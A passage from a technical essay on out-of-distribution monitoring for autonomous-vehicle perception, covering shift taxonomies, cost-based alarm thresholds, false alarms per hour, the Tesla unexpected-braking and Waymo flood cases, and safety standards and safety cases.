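The main support for a single monitor comes from Keser and colleagues, whose density model on foundation-model features flagged 84% of LostAndFound images and most bad-weather images. A single score is simpler to test and can cover an input that doesn't clearly fit either category. But the 84% is weak evidence that the score responds to small objects, because the streets in LostAndFound also differ from those in Cityscapes. Testing the model on the same streets without the objects would be a better control.

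One network can support both scores. The density model of Schmidt and colleagues uses the encoder that U3HS already runs for segmentation. A density model that scores individual patches could supply both, since fog raises the scores of almost all patches and a sofa raises only a few. Suppose road patches score 1 in clear air and 4 in fog, while sofa patches score 6 in clear air and 7 in fog. A fixed threshold of 5 detects the sofa in both conditions, but it would also flag the road once thicker fog raised the road's score above 5. Subtracting the image's median score from each patch would correct for this, unless a large object, such as an overturned lorry, fills most of the view.

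Keeping the scores entirely independent also has a drawback, because an object alarm means something different in fog. ATTA accounts for this by estimating the image-level shift and correcting the network before scoring the pixels. The Foggy LostAndFound results show that this design can fail because light fog can disturb the pixel scores without the first stage detecting it.

### A move to India

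Streets in India differ from those in Germany in their light, road surfaces and buildings. They also have auto-rickshaws, three-wheeled taxis for which Cityscapes has no class. Schmidt and colleagues classify all of IDD as a whole-image shift. That description fits IDD images with only cars and pedestrians, but images with auto-rickshaws also contain an unknown object.

The AUROC of 99.8% therefore doesn't show what the density model detected. It was just as high for A2D2, a dataset Audi recorded in Germany, which Schmidt and colleagues chose as a minor shift. A different camera may be enough to produce such a score. Comparing Indian images with and without auto-rickshaws would show whether the vehicles raise the score.

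When conditions change and unknown objects appear together, labels for whole datasets are too coarse, so a test needs separate labels for the image's conditions and for each object. Even then, people may disagree about whether an auto-rickshaw is a new class or an unusual car.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) separates semantic shift from covariate shift without using class names. It splits an image into low frequencies, which carry broad patches of brightness and colour, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. A change in the low frequencies counts as semantic shift, and a change only in the detail that accompanies them counts as covariate shift. This works badly on the road, because nightfall darkens large areas and would count as semantic shift, while a distant brick is mostly fine detail and might count as covariate shift.

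Another proposal is to replace the boundary with a scale, because it is hard to say exactly where the boundary lies. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP features to sort photographs into eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. It changed much less with covariate shift. However, in generated images with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors treated the style itself as unfamiliar.

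GradNorm was an exception, gaining only about 1.3 points per level of semantic shift, compared with 6.6 for a nearest-neighbour score. This fits GradNorm's success at detecting dense fog in Keser and colleagues' tests. Some methods that papers present as detectors of new classes may work better for monitoring image conditions.

### New classes that a classifier cannot detect

A benchmark may count an object as a new class even though the detector's training gave it no way to recognise the object as new. *Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with dog breeds. A classifier trained to tell collies, huskies and chihuahuas apart learns features that differ between breeds, so a beagle may stand out. If the training labels put all breeds into one class, "dog", the classifier learns to ignore those features and has no basis for treating a beagle as unknown.

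Their definition uses the average feature vector μᵢ of each training class. The semantic space contains every direction in which these averages differ:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

All remaining directions form the covariate space. Suppose a model has two features, one for size and one for cab shape. Cars average (4, 1) and pedestrians average (0, 1). The difference is (4, 0), so only size belongs to the semantic space. An auto-rickshaw at (4, 5) is the size of a car but has an unusual cab. The classifier has learned to ignore cab shape, so it gives the auto-rickshaw the same scores as a car. Adding a class for vans at (4, 3) would bring cab shape into the semantic space, and the auto-rickshaw could then stand out.

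Long and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a classifier's output can separate two classes that match in the semantic space. The proof assumes a linear classifier, balanced classes and bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. In a simulation with four features, three detection methods had AUROCs between 50.6% and 51.8% when the new class differed only in the covariate space. Their AUROCs rose to between 73% and 80% when it also differed in the semantic space.

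A benchmark with many such classes is unfair to the methods it compares, because the training labels cause them all to fail. Long and colleagues propose counting a class as unknown only if it is at least a fixed distance from every known class in the semantic space.

That rule makes comparisons between methods fairer but is less suitable for approving a vehicle, because it would remove the unknown objects that the model can't tell from known ones, and these still appear on the road. The proof also applies only to scores from the classifier. A density model on features from a foundation model may well register the shape of the cab, because those features did not come from training on the 19 Cityscapes classes.

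### Judging an input by the model's answer

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the question of which kind of shift an input has. They run the deployed classifier f on a test image x with true label y and ask whether the answer is right:

- Accept x if f(x) = y.
- Reject x if f(x) ≠ y.

A monitor should therefore accept a foggy image that the classifier labels correctly and reject a clear image that it labels incorrectly. It should reject every object from a new class, because the classifier cannot label it correctly. Whether a foggy image should be accepted can differ between two models, which is consistent with the results for U3HS and P2F.

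Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe this as a choice between detecting new classes and detecting failures, which affects which method looks best. Averly and Chao found that no single method was best across new classes, errors under changed conditions and errors on ordinary images. The plain maximum softmax score often beat more advanced methods at finding errors on familiar classes, with or without a change in conditions. They also found that errors under changed conditions were easier to detect when the image classifier was more robust. In some of the street tests, by contrast, the detection of new objects did not improve with robustness.

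The rule is harder to apply to driving. A classifier gives one answer per image, while a segmentation model gives about two million, one for each pixel, and some are wrong in every frame. Developers would have to judge each pixel or object separately, or set a minimum IoU below which an image counts as a failure. They would also have to redo these judgments whenever the model changes.

The rule also does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. It rejects both an auto-rickshaw labelled "car" and a carpet labelled "road", although the second error is usually far more dangerous.

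## From an alarm to a safe response

Some errors are far more dangerous than others, so developers can choose a monitor's threshold by assigning a penalty to each miss and each false alarm.

### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

Let π be the share of camera frames that contain a real hazard. At a threshold t, the monitor misses a share m(t) of those frames and wrongly flags a share f(t) of all the others. If a miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false, the expected cost per frame is

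C(t) = π · m(t) · C_miss + (1 − π) · f(t) · C_false

The best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a hazard, and developers compare two settings over a million frames:

| Threshold | Hazard frames caught | Hazard frames missed | Ordinary frames flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| High | 80% | 20 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

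The low threshold avoids 15 misses and adds about 9,000 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 600 times as bad as a false alarm. Hitting a pedestrian is certainly worse than 600 brief, gentle slowdowns. It may not be worse than 600 emergency stops in fast traffic, since some of those stops could cause collisions.

The right threshold therefore depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. For any given response, it should act when the probability p of a real hazard satisfies

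p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 600 times as bad as a false alarm, p has to exceed only 1/601, or about 0.17%, to justify a response. A vehicle can therefore be right to react to alarms that are nearly always false, as long as the reaction is mild. If the response were so disruptive that a miss was only three times as bad as a false alarm, p would have to exceed 25%. This is a reason to use several thresholds, with a low one for easing off the accelerator and a high one for braking hard.

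The calculation depends on how often real hazards occur, which nobody knows exactly. If they were ten times rarer, a miss would have to be 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the low threshold. Developers also need to convert the anomaly score into a probability, which requires recordings of both hazards and ordinary driving in realistic proportions.

### False alarms per hour

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames, it gives about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. With a real hazard in one frame in 10,000, only 3.6 of the hour's frames contain one, and a monitor that catches 95% of them gives 3.4 correct alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

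3.4 / (3.4 + 360) ≈ 0.9%

At the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,500 if half of its alarms were to be real. It would still give more than three false alarms an hour.

Requiring several alarms in a row removes few false alarms when errors persist from frame to frame. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame, for example, usually looks like one in the next. Suppose that after a false alarm, the next frame also gives one with a probability of 90%. The 360 flagged frames then form about 36 runs with an average length of ten frames. A run lasts at least three frames with a probability of 0.9², or 81%, so requiring three alarms in a row still leaves about 29 of the 36 false alarms. If errors in successive frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and would occur about once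 every 28 hours. Waiting for the two extra frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres.

Misses persist in the same way. A monitor that misses a brick because it looks like a patch of tar may miss it in every frame until the car is close. A detection rate of 95% per frame can mean that the monitor briefly loses each object now and then or, much worse, that it misses one object in twenty entirely. Adding a different type of sensor can help more than extra frames from the same camera, provided the new sensor's errors have different causes from the camera's.

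Developers should therefore count events as well as frames. A hazard that stays in view for four seconds appears in 40 frames, so 3.6 hazard frames an hour correspond to one hazard every 11 hours. The useful figures are the number of separate false alarms per hour and the share of hazards that the monitor detects early enough for the vehicle to respond.

### Why a pixel-level FPR95 does not fit

A published FPR95 can't be used in this calculation because it is a share of pixels, and the same share can produce very different numbers of false alarms. LARAD's rate on the obstacle track is 0.07% of road pixels, an average of roughly 570 pixels per image. Inserting it here would give a misleading 25 false alarms an hour. If the false pixels are scattered specks that a size filter removes, the vehicle gets no false alarms. If they form one connected patch in every image, it gets one in every frame.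 They could also all lie in one image out of a hundred, as a single false region of 57,000 pixels.

The "95" is also a share of pixels, so it doesn't give the share of objects that the monitor finds. The images come from datasets built to show unknown objects, whereas measuring an hourly false alarm rate requires long recordings of ordinary driving.

### The cost of braking for nothing

NHTSA began investigating reports of needless braking in Tesla cars in February 2022 and closed the investigation on 29 June 2026. Drivers had reported that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead in the lane. The investigation covered braking while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged, in an estimated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically complained that the car lost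 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many reports came from sunny days with shadows on the road.

The main danger is to the car behind. If its driver copies the change in speed after a delay τ, the gap between the two cars shrinks by

Δgap = Δv · τ

where Δv is the loss of speed. For a loss of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is 10 metres. A driver following 30 metres behind has room for this, but one following 9 metres behind does not.

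NHTSA identified no collisions. It judged that the gap to the traffic behind had not shrunk enough to cause one, and that the cars had stayed in their lanes. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing it did not rule out a safety defect. The drivers' overrides probably prevented some harm. A driverless taxi has nobody to press the accelerator, so we can't tell from these cars' record how dangerous the same braking would be in one.

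The case also doesn't show that an anomaly monitor failed. NHTSA named no component as the cause, though it found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released two software updates meant to address unexpected braking. But complaints to NHTSA also rose with news coverage, so their number is a poor measure of how often the cars braked unexpectedly.

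### Slowing down when conditions change

A vehicle in fog can't steer around it, so its options are to restore some of the lost information, slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list noise removal and backup sensors among the remedies for changed conditions. Both can help because the model's set of labels still includes the correct ones. For an unknown object, the researchers advise against any response that relies on a better prediction from the model.

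Slowing down helps because the vehicle needs less room to stop. If the perception model reliably detects people and cars at distance d, the speed v should satisfy

v·tᵣ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where tᵣ is the system's reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a detection distance of 80 metres allows about 93 km/h. If fog halves that distance, the limit falls to 64 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it falls to 51 km/h.

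Developers can't get d from an image-level anomaly score, so they have to measure the particular perception model's detection range in each kind of condition. Slowing down also doesn't correct every error, because a model that confidently labels an unlit pavement as road at 50 metres may still do so at 10.

The score will also hover around the threshold in patchy fog, which could make the car speed up and slow down repeatedly. Developers can prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the car might slow when the score exceeds 5 and return to normal speed only after the score has stayed below 3 for a minute.

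### How long a driver needs

A handover works only if there is a driver with enough time to take over. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The mean takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. These times end when the driver first steers or brakes, which happens before the driver has full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

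The UN's existing rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, give drivers more time than the average driver takes to react. After asking the driver to take over, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop. At 108 km/h, the car covers 300 metres in that time. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the usual upper limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 112 metres.

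A handover to the driver takes several seconds, which is too slow for an object 50 metres ahead. It suits predictable conditions such as dusk or forecast fog. In sudden glare, the system has to keep driving during those seconds with the same degraded perception that triggered the request. The timing of warnings is also a central question in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's performance in poor visibility.

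The rules differ for cars whose driver must watch the road throughout. Under the UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving. A driver supervising an assistance system should already be looking at the road and may react faster than one who has disengaged, but attention can drift, as it did in the Tempe crash.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, requires a system that relies on a driver as its fallback to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over. China published the standard on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

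Stopping is not always safe either. A car that stops in its lane on a foggy motorway becomes an obstacle that other drivers may see too late, but reaching the hard shoulder means changing lanes with impaired perception. Developers can reduce both risks by having the car leave the motorway at the next exit while its perception is still good enough.

### Braking or steering for an unknown object

An unknown object has a position, so the vehicle can respond to it without changing the rest of its driving. The anomaly score marks the object in the image, and the geometric methods described earlier give its distance and height. The vehicle must then either brake or steer around it.

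The distance needed for braking grows with the square of the speed, but the distance for steering grows only in proportion to it. Moving sideways by a distance y takes about

t = 2√(y/a_y)

if the car accelerates sideways at a_y for the first half and slows its sideways movement at the same rate for the second. To move 2 metres at 4 m/s², it needs 1.4 seconds. At 108 km/h it travels 42 metres in that time, compared with 64 metres to stop at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, steering takes almost 20 metres and braking less than 14. With these values, braking needs less room below about 71 km/h and steering needs less above it. Steering also requires a free lane and a correct prediction of where the object will go, which Uber's software lacked in Tempe.

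Ferreira and colleagues describe a simple rule for an industrial robot, which stops for any obstacle. The robot compares its braking distance with the distance to whatever its laser detects. They consider this rule too conservative for a car's emergency braking, which should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser signal alone doesn't distinguish the two. When an object is unknown, the car can't choose its response by class, so it has to use size, height and measured movement instead.

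The vehicle can also respond in stages. Suppose a weak alarm makes it brake gently from 108 km/h, at 2 m/s² for two seconds. Its speed falls to 94 km/h, and the distance it would need for a hard stop falls from 64 to 48 metres. By then the vehicle is 56 metres closer to the object, so the object covers more pixels and more laser beams hit it. If the object turns out to be a shadow, the passengers have lost a few seconds. If the score rises, the vehicle brakes hard from a lower speed. This works only when the first alarm comes early enough, which it often doesn't for small debris.

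### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then continued at reduced speed. Waymo describes the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, its vehicles may slow but not stop when they detect such water.

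By this account, the car detected the hazard but responded inadequately. Waymo left the cause field blank, so the filing doesn't show whether the software misjudged the depth, gave the detection too little weight or went wrong in some other way.

Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drive. On the day of the incident, it applied weather-related controls and map changes to all 3,791 affected driving systems to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded that a permanent remedy was still under development.

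A company can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) in this way within hours and without retraining a model, but passengers then can't travel when or where the limits apply. The limits also protect only against flooding that Waymo expects from weather data and maps. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, and a car that reaches it still has to detect the water and respond on its own.

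The limits soon proved insufficient. According to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm in May, and the company paused its service in six cities. The pause was a much broader restriction of the same kind as the earlier limits. The cars may not have broken those limits, because the Atlanta streets may have had lower speed limits than the roads in the recall. Stopping in floodwater is also a different failure from driving on through it.

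Waymo used operating limits again a few weeks later. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers a June recall of up to 3,871 systems, for which Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a working camera and a working model miss a pedestrian in fog. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as short circuits. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios safer by changing the system or limiting its use. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests until they can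 argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This work continues after release because new hazards may appear in traffic.

"Unknown" means something different here than in research on perception models. A foggy night can be OOD for a model even though its developers know about the danger and have planned for it. A child hidden behind a parked car may appear in familiar images, yet the scenario counts as unknown if no developer thought of it. An anomaly monitor can detect some unknown scenarios during a drive, but it can't replace searching for them beforehand.

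ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers have to define the inputs that a model should handle, derive safety requirements for it, and check whether the datasets cover those inputs. They also have to plan how to observe the model in operation and combine the evidence into an argument for its safety. For the night street and the sofa, this means deciding in advance which part of the system deals with each. The specification doesn't set a universal FPR95 or mIoU threshold for considering a perception model safe.

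A UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under two international agreements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers must provide evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk", monitor its performance continuously and record safety-relevant data. The rules don't cover driver assistance.

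They were not yet in force in early October 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member states of the regulation under the older agreement. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Countries that voted for the parallel text under the other agreement, including the United States and China, don't have to recognise each other's approvals.

According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an early 2026 draft of the rules requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, including weather, lighting and other road users. The system must also "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. This wording doesn't list object classes, so a manufacturer could hardly excuse a collision with an object such as a sofa because the model had never learned to recognise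 it.

The draft sets few numerical tests for such cases. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A proposed amendment from June, listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures, for example through fallback operation, redundancy or switching off automated functions. This approach can cover objects that no regulator thought of, but it relies heavily on assessors examining the manufacturer's argument critically.

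### What a monitor adds to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain where a monitor fits into a safety case. Developers can guarantee safety only within the operational design domain (ODD), and the model covers only part of the ODD. The paper illustrates the gaps with a traffic-sign detector for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. Even with enough data, the model may have failed to learn a sign because of how developers trained it.

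An input monitor can help with the Chinese sign and perhaps with the rare one, but it will probably rate the third as familiar. The safety case therefore needs other evidence about errors on familiar inputs, such as tests on labelled images.

For unknown objects, the safety argument has to cover the whole sequence from detection to response. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of dangerous objects, 90% of those detections come early enough, and the vehicle then avoids the object in 98% of cases. The whole sequence then succeeds for about 84% of dangerous objects (0.95 · 0.90 · 0.98). An excellent AUROC supports only part of the 95% figure, and the Waymo filing shows why the 98% figure needs separate evidence.

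If a monitor detects all of 59 independently chosen objects, developers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of objects of that kind, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Fifty-nine frames of the same tyre count as only one object. The obstacle track has 388 objects but only 31 types, and researchers chose them all, so even a perfect score there would be weak evidence of how well a monitor detects the debris on a particular motorway. For false alarms, 3,000 hours of representative driving without needless hard braking would give developers 95% confidence that it happens less than once per 1,000 hours.

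A monitor can also supply evidence after release. If the safety case assumes that the vehicle spends 1% of its time in fog, but developers estimate 4% from the monitor's records, they have to revise the safety case. Hodge and colleagues want vehicles to log violations of such assumptions during operation, and developers to plan the response to each alert in advance. The plan should cover the immediate action, how to assess the severity of the problem, and how to correct it.

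The logs omit hazards that the monitor misses. Alarms might become less frequent because the roads have become more ordinary, or because a dirty lens has made the monitor less sensitive. To distinguish these cases, developers need collision reports, records of interventions by drivers or remote operators, and a random sample of drives without alarms. They need to check again after each software update, because a retrained perception model can make different errors under conditions that the monitor scores the same as before.
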